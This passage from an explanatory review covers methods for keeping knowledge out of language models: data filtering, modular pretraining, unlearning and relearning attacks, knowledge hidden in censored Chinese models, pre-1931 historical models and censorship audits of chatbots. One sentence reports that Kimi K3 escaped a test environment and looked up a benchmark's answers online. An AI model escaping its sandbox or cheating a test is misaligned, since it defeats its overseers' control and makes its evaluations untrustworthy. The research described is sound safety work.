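When a long article contains one dangerous paragraph, a document filter must either discard the whole article or keep the paragraph. Models can learn from short fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

Rathi and Radford (*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, January 2026) tried removing individual tokens from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. A small classifier used the words on both sides of each token to decide whether it was medical, since "virus" can also be a computer security term. In the stronger version, the training software replaced the medical tokens with a placeholder and never trained the model to predict them.

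Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both effects grew with model size, because unfiltered models improve at medicine much faster than filtered ones as they get larger.

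The practical difference between the methods is smaller than the 7,000-fold figure suggests. Extra computation improves prediction by smaller and smaller amounts, so a moderate gap in prediction can correspond to a very large ratio of computation. On two medical exams, models trained with either kind of filtering scored near chance.

The two methods differed more on written answers to common health questions, where token filtering did far more damage. One filtered model described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". The filtered models kept their knowledge of other subjects, apart from a slight loss in biology.

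Rathi and Radford found that the filtering method affects how easily a model can be trained to refuse questions about a subject it was kept from learning. After refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed from its data refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary requests. The model with whole medical documents removed from its data refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

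The researchers think that the token-filtered model only has to detect unfamiliar words, which is easier than classifying a passage as toxic or not. The same explanation implies that such a model is poor at distinguishing one withheld subject from another, so a developer would struggle to make it refuse questions about infectious disease while answering those about neurology.

### Training against the withheld text

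Filtering doesn't stop a model from quickly learning the removed text later. O'Brien and colleagues tried to add some protection by having Claude rewrite the biology documents with false information and training the filtered models on the result. This often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

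Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by training the model against some of the removed text. They also used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and filtered out the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one step that made the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents.

With filtering alone, a model of about a billion weights needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. Adding suppression raised that to 2.09 million, or 20 times as many. In the smallest models, suppression only tripled the amount. It reduced general ability only slightly, though it did some harm to performance in biology.

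Glarou and Jaggi point out that even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. They trained only one model of each kind at each size, and they leave open whether the method would work on truly hazardous knowledge.

### One training run, several levels of access

Some people have good reasons to use a model that understands viruses or software flaws. A developer that relies on filtering has to train a separate model for each group of users, which is far too expensive for the largest models. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a method called GRAM that produces all the versions in a single training run.

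A GRAM model has a large core and a small module for each restricted subject, such as virology. Ordinary text trains the core. Text about virology always trains the virology module and only sometimes trains the core, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. The developer switches off or deletes that module to produce a version that lacks virology.

The researchers tested a model of 800 million weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. A developer can switch on any combination of the four modules, which gives 16 versions of the model. Versions of it closely matched five separately filtered models, in both the knowledge they contained and the knowledge they lacked, with a fifth as much training.

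GRAM clearly outperformed filtering when the researchers labelled only half of the training text by subject. They measured what fraction of a full model's training was needed to match each version on the withheld subjects, so 0 would be ideal and 1 would mean that nothing was missing. Filtering scored 0.85 and GRAM scored 0.60. A filter lets unlabelled virology text through, and the whole model learns from it. In GRAM, the virology module seems to absorb much of that text because it already specialises in the subject, so removing the module also removes that knowledge.

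Anthropic's Fable, by contrast, still has the knowledge that its safeguards keep from users. A GRAM version without its cybersecurity module would have much less of that knowledge, so a user who got past the safeguards would gain less.

The method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion weights, but nobody knows whether post-training would blur the separation between modules. The durability test used only about half a million tokens of further training, and Roland and colleagues expect that more training would restore some of the missing knowledge. They add that perhaps no method can separate a dangerous subject from a useful one that overlaps heavily with it.

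### Viral proteins and genomes

Some biological models learn from sequences instead of prose. A protein language model reads proteins as strings of letters, one for each amino acid, and learns to predict missing letters. Scientists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers typically publish the models' weights, and their usual safeguard has been to filter the training data.

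The developers of Evo 2, a model of genomes, trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include animals, plants and fungi. The open version of ESM3, a protein model, was also trained without many viral proteins. Other researchers later found that further training on the excluded genomes improved some of Evo 2's abilities with viruses. They had no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so they couldn't tell how much of the lost ability had come back.

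Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, made that comparison possible for proteins. They trained models with the design of ESM-2, an older protein model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the proteins in a standard database and others on only the non-viral ones. Filtering made the larger models worse at three kinds of prediction about viral proteins but hardly changed their predictions about other proteins.

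The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size, as it had with medical text. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

The effect of filtering varied widely between viruses. Most of the lost ability was in predictions about retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the unfiltered models had done best. Filtering made almost no difference to the largest model's predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza. A filter that looks effective on average could therefore do very little to limit what a model can predict about a particular virus that worries a government.

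The filter was also cheap to undo. Further training on the withheld proteins brought even the largest model back to the unfiltered level for less than $80 of computing, though the cost rose with model size. That figure excludes the cost of finding the data, which is small for proteins because most of the data is public.

| Experiment | What counts as recovery | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, biology, 6.9 billion weights | Answers to questions | Resistance up to about 300 million tokens |
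| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, 1 billion weights, filtering only | Predicting medical papers | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, medicine, 1 billion weights, with suppression | Predicting medical papers | 2.09 million tokens |
| Maiwald and colleagues, viral proteins, 3 billion weights | Predicting viral proteins | At most 1.4 billion tokens |

The last column isn't a valid basis for ranking the methods. A model can probably get much better at predicting medical papers just by learning how they are written, which takes little text, but it needs the facts to answer questions. A token of protein sequence also isn't comparable to a token of English.

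The experiments also disagree about whether filtered knowledge is harder to restore in larger models. Rathi and Radford, Roland and colleagues, and Maiwald and colleagues all found that filtering creates a larger gap in larger models. But Rathi and Radford's larger models needed a smaller share of their original training to recover, while Maiwald and colleagues found the reverse for protein prediction. The answer matters a great deal for the largest open-weight models, which have hundreds of times as many weights as any model in the table.

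### Restricting the data at its source

If computing is cheap, the main obstacle to restoring a filtered model's missing knowledge is getting the data. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on who can use the models or obtain the data. They cite a 2026 proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, *Securing dual-use pathogen data of concern*, to control data on particular pathogens. Under such controls, institutions holding hazardous data would give it to approved researchers instead of posting it publicly.

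Controls like these would address the weaknesses of filtering, because a model can't learn from a dataset that its developer never obtained, and a chatbot can't find it by searching. They would also make it harder for someone to restore the knowledge through further training. In the *Courier* example, the equivalent would be not publishing the story at all, instead of publishing it and blocking a crawler.

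The protein experiment suggests that the controls could be fairly narrow. When Maiwald and colleagues filtered out only some virus families, the models mostly got worse at those families and not at others, so they could not easily infer the missing proteins from related ones. Removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans took out 0.11% of the database. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives took out 4.8%, over 40 times as much, but the effect on a 650-million-weight model's predictions about viral proteins was only about 1.6 times as large.

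Data that are already public are much harder to control because anyone may have a copy, just as training datasets still hold web pages that publishers have since closed to crawlers. New controls would therefore be most effective for data that laboratories have yet to produce. They would also slow legitimate work on vaccines and treatments, and nobody has measured how much they would reduce risk. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well models predict viral proteins, but not whether someone could use the models to cause harm.

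### Why Kimi K3.1 Pro can still hack

The Chinese company Moonshot AI tried removing dangerous material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading open-weight model it released in October 2026. The model belongs to a series with nearly 3 trillion weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on, although the company had not set out to teach it to hack.

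Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that has a model practise tasks and reinforces its successes. It removed those materials and tasks but kept the ordinary coding tasks.

Moonshot then compared versions with and without the removal on its own test, in which the model must exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

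With the security material included, the new training would have added about 57 percentage points to K3's score. Removing that material reduced the gain by fewer than 10 points, leaving about five-sixths of it. The removal also doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks to 19%, but a person who wants to break into a computer may need only one success.

The removal probably came too late to do more. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a post-trained version of K3, so it started with everything K3 had learned in pretraining, presumably including plenty about computer security. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, kept the withheld documents out of training from the beginning.

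Hacking also overlaps with ordinary programming far more than the biology of a particular virus overlaps with general knowledge. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what it does and test its guesses, and Moonshot kept training K3.1 Pro in those skills. GRAM's success with cybersecurity doesn't contradict this explanation, because Roland and colleagues measured how well their model predicted security research papers, and a model could do badly at that and still be good at finding bugs.

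The test also gives the model much of what it needs, including the program's source code and a short hint. Filtering also made little difference in the similar biology test where the model could read the abstract. A model with internet access may look up missing information. Constantin reports that in August K3 escaped from a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

Moonshot's figures can't show how much each of these causes contributed. A filter that missed half the security material would produce much the same result. To measure each cause's contribution, the company would have to train a comparable model from scratch without the material, at enormous cost.

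Moonshot says it wants to avoid releasing an open-weight model that pushes hacking ability beyond what is already available, rather than to keep the model ignorant of hacking. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that nobody has reviewed for years. According to Moonshot, closed models released at least three months earlier are still better at hacking than K3.1 Pro. By that standard, 81% could count as a success, although the claim rests on Moonshot's own test.

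The weights are now on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The 81% figure describes the model before anyone else trained it further. Text about computer security is plentiful and mostly free, so the lost ability may be easier to restore than knowledge of rare laboratory work.

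## Removing knowledge after training, and what a model can infer without it

Developers have to filter data before training, but they often discover problems afterwards. Someone may ask a company to erase their personal data, or a tester may find that a finished model answers questions about dangerous viruses. Retraining a large model without the unwanted text usually costs too much, so researchers use unlearning, which alters the existing model.

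The idea of removing knowledge from a trained model has attracted policymakers since about 2016, because EU data protection law gives people a right to have companies erase their data. Erasing data from a model is harder than deleting a row from a database, because each document slightly changes billions of weights during training, and many other documents change the same weights.

Most unlearning methods therefore train the model a little further, with a different objective. The simplest, gradient ascent, makes the model less likely to produce the unwanted text, instead of more likely as in ordinary training. It is usually combined with ordinary training on other text to preserve the model's other abilities. Another method, RMU, pushes the model's internal activity towards a random pattern when the unwanted subject comes up and is designed to leave it unchanged otherwise. A third trains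 the model on wrong answers.

### Removing a fact or hiding it

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, argued that people use "unlearning" to mean both removal, which takes away the effect of particular documents on the weights, and suppression, which stops the model from producing particular content, whatever its weights hold.

The surest way to remove a document is to train a new model without it, but Bogen and colleagues point out that even this doesn't guarantee what the model will output. A model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman might still draw something like him by combining patterns it learned from other data.

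In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made this distinction testable. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer, the weights should be the same, apart from random variation, whichever year is correct. Formally, the mutual information I(U(θ), Y) between the weights after unlearning, U(θ), and the true answer, Y, should be zero.

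Nobody can directly measure how much information unlearning leaves in a large model's weights, so researchers estimated it by retraining. They applied unlearning to sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of major twentieth-century events, then retrained the model on four-fifths of the facts (628 questions) and tested it on the remaining 157. Learning the year of one event shouldn't help a model date another, so any accuracy it regains on the test questions has to come from information still in the weights.

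Researchers used three unlearning methods on facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining. With each method, retraining restored at least 88% of the model's original accuracy on those facts, which suggests that the methods had mostly hidden the facts instead of removing them. Retraining still brought the facts back when the researchers applied RMU, one of the three methods, so heavily that it badly damaged knowledge the model was supposed to keep.

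Retraining can restore unlearned knowledge even when the text is about a different subject. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored performance after unlearning. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes an experiment in which ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities that RMU had suppressed. Circuit Breaking had the same weakness in the biology experiments. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes such failures largely to syntax, so harmless sentences may bring knowledge back if they are structured like the forgotten ones.

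Some studies report better results because they test unlearning on invented facts. Deeb and Roger also trained a model on random birthdays for made-up people and then tried to remove that information. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%, so accuracy was at most 35%, close to the 31% for a model that had never seen the birthdays. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), models that handle both pictures and text lost facts about invented people and landmarks almost at once, but kept facts about real ones from pretraining much longer.

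The invented facts were isolated from the models' other knowledge, and the models had learned them last, in a short extra round of training. Either could explain why the facts were easy to remove. A company that demonstrates unlearning on made-up people has therefore shown little about whether it can remove facts about a real person whose name appears across the web.

### The best results of 2025 and 2026

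*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the strongest results on Deeb and Roger's test. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Questions | Accuracy before unlearning | RMU: after unlearning, then after retraining | Best new method: after unlearning, then after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 25.9%, then 31.6% |
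| Biology | 64.0% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 22.8%, then 26.4% |
| Years of events | 68.4% | 33.0%, then 64.3% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

The new method also damaged the model's general knowledge much less than RMU did. The model scored 65.1% on a general knowledge test before unlearning, above 63% after the new method, and between 45% and 57% after RMU.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference through the model's internal activity, which varies mostly along a few directions that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes those shared directions, so retraining on some of the facts reverses the change for all of them. In their simplified mathematical account, T steps of retraining reverse a fraction 1 − exp(−cσ²T) of the change along a direction, where σ² is the variance of the activity along it and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred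 times as many steps to restore. Their method leaves the shared directions alone and changes the many directions with less variance.

Xiao and colleagues' method may exploit a weakness in the retraining test. Deeb and Roger warned that retraining a model on some facts could fail to reveal others it still holds if the unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model. Xiao and colleagues' method could have that effect because it moves the changes to directions that carry the details of individual texts. Their scores show that an attacker can't easily recover one fact by retraining on others, but are weaker evidence that the fact is gone. The team leaves other recovery routes, such as compressing the weights, for later research. Compression has revived supposedly forgotten knowledge in other models.

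*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) describes applying unlearning to a model, then training a new model from fresh weights to imitate it. The new model resisted retraining much better than the unlearned model, presumably because it learned that model's behaviour without the knowledge left in its weights. Developers don't have to label all their pretraining data for this, as they would for filtering, but they do have to pay for another training run.

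Adding RMU to Glarou and Jaggi's filtered billion-weight model increased the amount of medical text it needed to catch up with an unfiltered model by only about half. Their own method of suppression during pretraining increased it far more. RMU's effect was about as small at every model size they tried.

Removal is most precise when developers plan for it before training. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a design that resembles GRAM's modules but works on single documents. Some of the model's neurons (its internal units) are active for every document, and each document also activates its own small selection from a second pool. Training on other documents constantly interferes with what the shared neurons store, so a detail that appears in only one document is stored mostly in that document's own selection. To remove the document,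 the developer stops using that selection.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with a billion weights on about 6 million Wikipedia articles and could remove any one article from it. Facts found only in that article mostly disappeared, while facts repeated in other articles survived. Gradient ascent and a related method damaged both kinds of fact at about the same rate. They also removed the Harry Potter books from a model, and the removal withstood retraining that undid ordinary unlearning in fewer than ten steps.

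A developer can't add this design to an existing model, and it removes only what the model learned from a particular source. If the *Courier*'s article were one of the documents, switching off its neurons should remove what the model learned about the brother-in-law, unless a blogger had retold the story, because the blog would be a separate document with its own neurons.

### Facts inside censored models

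Political censorship in Chinese models lets researchers look for hidden knowledge that nobody planted for an experiment. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions on subjects such as Falun Gong, the Tiananmen protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts that one Western model had generated and another had checked.

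The models often gave false answers but occasionally gave true ones to the same questions. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller Qwen model supplied 26% of the facts. After further training on general examples of honesty, it supplied 73%. The examples weren't about the censored subjects, so the model must have learned those facts earlier.

Both models could also recognise many of their own falsehoods. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's and asked whether it was accurate, the Qwen models judged it nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Simple detectors trained on unrelated statements could also use the models' internal activity to separate many true answers from false ones. The detectors may partly respond to the style of official propaganda, but that wouldn't explain where the smaller model's extra facts came from.

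The researchers favoured questions that produced a mixture of true and false answers over questions that the models always refused. The 73% therefore doesn't measure how much a model knows about subjects on which it never gives a true answer. It is also unclear whether the missing 27% is still hidden or was never learned. The researchers found the same general pattern in three much larger Chinese models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none of their techniques eliminated false answers.

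Other evidence comes from the probabilities a model assigns to statements before it chooses any words. *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) compared these probabilities for true and false statements on eight sensitive topics. Under the neutral heading "Tiananmen Square events", a censored model gave a much higher probability to the true statement that the government had used military force against civilian protesters. Under a more provocative heading, it gave a much lower probability to the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre than to a false alternative. The two examples test different facts, so they can't isolate the effect of tone, but the first is good evidence that the model had learned about the killings.

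DeepSeek's models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and the answer doesn't always match the reasoning. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), 11.1% of DeepSeek's valid answers contained no words relevant to the topic, although the reasoning did. Some of these answers may just have used different words, but the mismatch was greatest on politically sensitive questions.

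Companies have also retrained censored models to answer questions they had avoided. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had trained further on subjects the original avoided. Because the training covered those subjects, we can't tell from the new answers which facts DeepSeek's model already contained. Retraining may also not remove all of the censorship. Casademunt and colleagues cite earlier research that found refusals in line with the Chinese Communist Party's positions even in "decensored" models.

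Retraining can also weaken censorship by accident. DeepSeek trained a version of Meta's Llama to imitate R1, and Casademunt and colleagues found that this model gave false answers about the censored subjects much less often than R1 did. They suggest that it kept some of Llama's uncensored behavior.

### Naming a city from its distances

Even if a developer removes every statement of a fact, the remaining text may imply it. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could work out a missing fact from clues scattered across its training documents.

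The researchers invented labels such as "City 50337" for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They then trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short exchanges for each place, giving its distance or direction from known cities. One exchange might say that City 50337 is about 16,900 km from Sydney, but none gave its real name. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model couldn't pick up the name of a nearby city. The researchers also altered the distances slightly so that the model couldn't match them with figures it had memorised.

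A city's distance from Sydney places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Its distance from a second city gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which of those points is the city. A person could work this out with a globe and all the documents. The model was trained on the clues separately, had none of them in front of it when the researchers asked their questions, and had to answer without working anything out in writing.

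GPT-3.5 named the correct city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred to choose a common food in the unnamed city, giving the correct dish a probability of 57% from a list that included dishes from neighbouring countries. Putting up to 200 of the clues in the prompt, again without written reasoning, worked worse than training on them.

The ability was unreliable on harder problems. In another test, the model learned the results of individual coin tosses and had to infer how biased each coin was. Telling a 70% chance of heads from an 80% chance with reasonable confidence required combining at least 122 tosses. The model's answers leaned in the right direction but were often wrong. It also did poorly at identifying two mathematical rules that the researchers had mixed together without naming either.

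Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time probably couldn't infer dangerous knowledge this way. The study's training sets also made inference easier, because they contained thousands of clean clues about one hidden fact. Ordinary training text would contain fewer clues, scattered among irrelevant documents.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to compare them. For example, its average error in predicting distances was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5. The two models may differ in more than size, so the comparison only suggests that larger models do better. Current chatbots can make these inferences more easily because they can search for the clues and reason in writing before answering. Once the distances are in a model's context, finding the city is ordinary geometry.

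Ghosal and colleagues found a more everyday version of the problem in their Wikipedia experiment. They retrained a model from scratch without certain articles, which is the most thorough removal method available. For some facts that had appeared only in those articles, the new model still rated the correct answer as more likely than plausible wrong ones. They call these "inferred facts". The test is lenient, since a model can pass it with an educated guess, but someone who wanted the fact kept secret might not care how the model got it.

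A model could infer part of the *Courier*'s story in the same way, even if a developer removed the article and every retelling. A company register would still list the owner of the firm that won the port contract, and an old wedding notice would still record his marriage to the minister's sister. Neither document mentions corruption or the resignation, so a filter for the story would miss both. A model that connected them would know that the firm's owner is the minister's brother-in-law, but not that two officials objected in writing, because no remaining document implies it.

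Most unlearning tests cover only the deleted fact. *GONE* (2026) proposes a broader score that measures whether the model still gives the fact when researchers rephrase the question, reverse it or reach the answer through a chain of related facts.

### Models that stop in 1913 or 1930

Historical language models are a larger test of the same idea. Their developers train them only on text from before a chosen date, which should leave out everything that happened later. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), the report on a set of Polish models trained on text from before 1918, lists several others, including the Ranke-4B models, whose cutoffs range from 1913 to 1946. Historians want models without hindsight, and economists want to test forecasts on models whose training data can't include the outcome.

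Telling a modern model to forget what happened after a certain date doesn't work well. In *ExAnte* (2025), a model that was supposed to use nothing from after 2010 still wrote that the television series *Game of Thrones* ran from 2011 to 2019. Its developers had trained it on data from those years, and the instruction couldn't remove what it had learned.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has about half as many weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens of books, parliamentary debates and other writing from 1700 to 1913.

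Both models show little knowledge of events after their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues asked them about 1,744 historical events and counted an answer as recall if it gave correct information that wasn't in the question. The conversational version of talkie recalled 53.3% of events from before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it. For one version of TypewriterLM, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. The rate after the cutoff has to be compared with the rate before it, because a model that recalls little overall will also show few leaks of later knowledge.

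Some information from after the cutoff date did leak into talkie. When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed some of his legislation, though it got several dates wrong. It also has some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. A few direct questions can quickly find leaks like these, which a random sample of events can miss.

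Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials that a library catalogue had dated by their first year. Later volumes of a journal founded before 1913 could therefore pass the filter. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books can also let in later information. Levine and colleagues also found that current AI transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts into the text of old pages.

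Post-training can also introduce modern influences. Levine and colleagues used Claude models to judge talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and after this training an earlier version wrote in bulleted lists like a modern chatbot. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing TypewriterLM's practice answers to contain only words from the historical source passage and common words such as "the" and "this".

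So far, these models can work out only a little for themselves. Levine and colleagues gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few short example programs in Python, a programming language created decades later, and allowed them 100 attempts at each new problem. The correct solutions were all one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best one, talkie was shown a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. It seems to have understood that decoding reverses encoding, but it had examples to work from and didn't have to invent programming.

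Levine and colleagues also scored short descriptions of historical events by how surprising they were, with a higher score when talkie gave the words a lower probability. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The smaller rise for the 1930s and 1940s may mean that older text contains hints of what came next, but later documents that leaked into the training data would have the same effect. The researchers ask whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915, but neither talkie nor TypewriterLM has done anything close to that.

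A larger model with cleaner text might infer considerably more from the same documents than these two models did, so their limits don't show that scattered clues are harmless in a modern model. Both learned from far less text than a leading model does, and much of it was badly transcribed. In one experiment, models trained on raw machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts.

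### Which facts a developer can remove

A developer has the best chance of keeping a fact out of a model when few documents mention it and nobody could guess it. A private person's date of birth is a good example, because no other fact implies it. If the date appears on only one page, removing that page before training should keep the model from learning it. The written objections in the *Courier*'s story are similar as long as the newspaper is the only source. Removing such a fact from a finished model is harder, and a developer who tries should check whether the fact returns after retraining.

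It is hardest to keep a model from learning a fact that much of the remaining text repeats or assumes. The Second World War shapes later maps, treaties, novels, family histories and the biographies of almost everyone alive at the time. To keep the war out of talkie, the developers discarded everything published after 1930, but some information about it still got in. Keeping a modern model ignorant of the Tiananmen killings would be a similar but smaller task, because the killings also come up in memoirs and in writing about sanctions, anniversaries and the lives of exiles. It is much easier to train the model not to discuss them.

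## Tests of what released chatbots refuse or distort

Researchers can test whether a chatbot stays silent on a subject by asking it the same questions many times and comparing its answers with those of other chatbots. They don't need the weights or the training text, so they can test any product on the market. But they can't see the reasons for the answers.

### 145 questions about Chinese politics

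*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, February 2026) reported how nine models answered 145 questions. The questions covered events censored on Chinese social media, subjects of Human Rights Watch reports on China, and topics whose Wikipedia pages China had blocked individually. Most simply asked for information, such as "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu". A model can answer a question once and refuse it the next time, so the researchers usually asked each question in 100 separate conversations.

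When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused between 0% and 2.8%.

The differences in accuracy were less consistent. An answer counted as completely inaccurate if it left out the key facts, for example that Gao Yu is a journalist the authorities arrested. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the GPT models. But the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was only about 8%.

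The Chinese models also gave shorter answers on average, even when refusals were excluded. But ChatGLM's answers averaged 447 characters, more than GPT-4's or Llama 2's, according to Pan and Xu's supporting information. Much of the difference between the two groups comes from GPT-4o, which wrote nearly 1,000 characters per answer.

In one of the wrong answers, a Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. In another, a model asked about the democracy activist Wei Jingsheng replied that no official information in China identified him as one. In a third, about internet censorship, a model said that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law", without mentioning the Great Firewall. The answer about Liu could be an ordinary error by a model with little information about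 him. The other two are less likely to result from a lack of information, because they closely follow the official line.

Most of these models are old. Seven of the nine date from 2023, and the researchers added only DeepSeek and GPT-4o in 2025.

### Does training text explain the gap?

Pan and Xu concluded that learning from a censored web may partly explain why Chinese models refuse more than American ones, but can't explain the whole gap. If it did, they reasoned, a model should refuse much more often in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages within each model was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

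The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is an imperfect test of it because changing the language of a question doesn't change what the model learned. In Waight and colleagues' experiment, Chinese state media also affected Llama's answers in other languages, though less strongly. A small difference between languages could therefore mean that training text in one language influences answers in another.

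Pan and Xu also looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects such as Xi Jinping, China's charity law and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The Chinese models refused these far less often, so general caution or weak technology can't account for all their refusals. But this comparison doesn't rule out gaps in the training text. The researchers had checked that information on these subjects was available on Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, and a model trained on the Chinese web would know most about the subjects covered there.

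The study's software counted a short answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "sorry", "I cannot" or "I do not know". A model that answered "I do not know" because it had never read about a protest in a small village would therefore count as refusing to discuss it.

The pattern of refusals is better evidence that models withhold information rather than lack it. BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, including the Tiananmen protests, and less often on local protests that few people outside China have heard of. If a lack of information caused the refusals, it should have refused more often on the obscure protests. The evidence that Qwen models contain facts about Tiananmen that they usually don't give supports the same conclusion.

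Pan and Xu attribute the refusals mainly to Chinese regulation but don't claim to have proved it. The version of ChatGLM they tested came out before China's rules took effect in August 2023, and it refused far less often than the later Chinese models. That fits their explanation, but it is only one model, and its developers may have been less cautious because it began as an academic project.

### When the service deletes the answer

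Some apparent refusals come from the chatbot service blocking output, not from the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues examined this blocking in five Chinese chatbots in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, a paper for a security conference in February 2026. In March 2025 they put 80 sensitive questions to each service in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, five times each. They also decrypted the traffic between each service and their own browser to read text that the service sent but never displayed.

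When asked who leads China, Qwen wrote an ordinary answer naming Xi Jinping. The service then replaced the answer with a content security warning. A researcher who saw only the final screen might have recorded a refusal, although the model had answered correctly.

Baidu's chatbot blocked 186 of the 240 questions at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and ByteDance's Doubao 14, with each language version of a question counted separately. Blocks that stopped a question before the model could respond were very consistent, and four of the services blocked the same questions this way on every attempt. Blocks on answers were much less predictable. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked an answer to a question at least once, only 29 were blocked on all five attempts, probably because the model worded its answer differently each time.

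Three of the five services, including DeepSeek and Kimi, sometimes blocked a conversation after searching the web and sending the results to the user's computer, but before answering. Across all five, the most common sources in search results included sites that China blocks, such as Wikipedia and the New York Times.

Users often can't tell whether a refusal comes from the model or from separate blocking software. Doubao's blocking software displays "Sorry, I can't answer your question", which looks like a refusal by the model. Ablove and colleagues could identify it as a block because the service also sent a notification suggesting a change of subject. They did not study refusals by the models themselves, so Doubao's low count of blocks doesn't show that it is the most open of the five. ByteDance may rely more on post-training.

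The researchers found the same kinds of blocking outside China, when they connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately avoids these blocks.

Pan and Xu sent their questions through the companies' programming interfaces (APIs), so their figures may leave out some of what happens in the chat window. When they tried the chatbots by hand, Ernie Bot sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history.

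### Protest flyers and limericks

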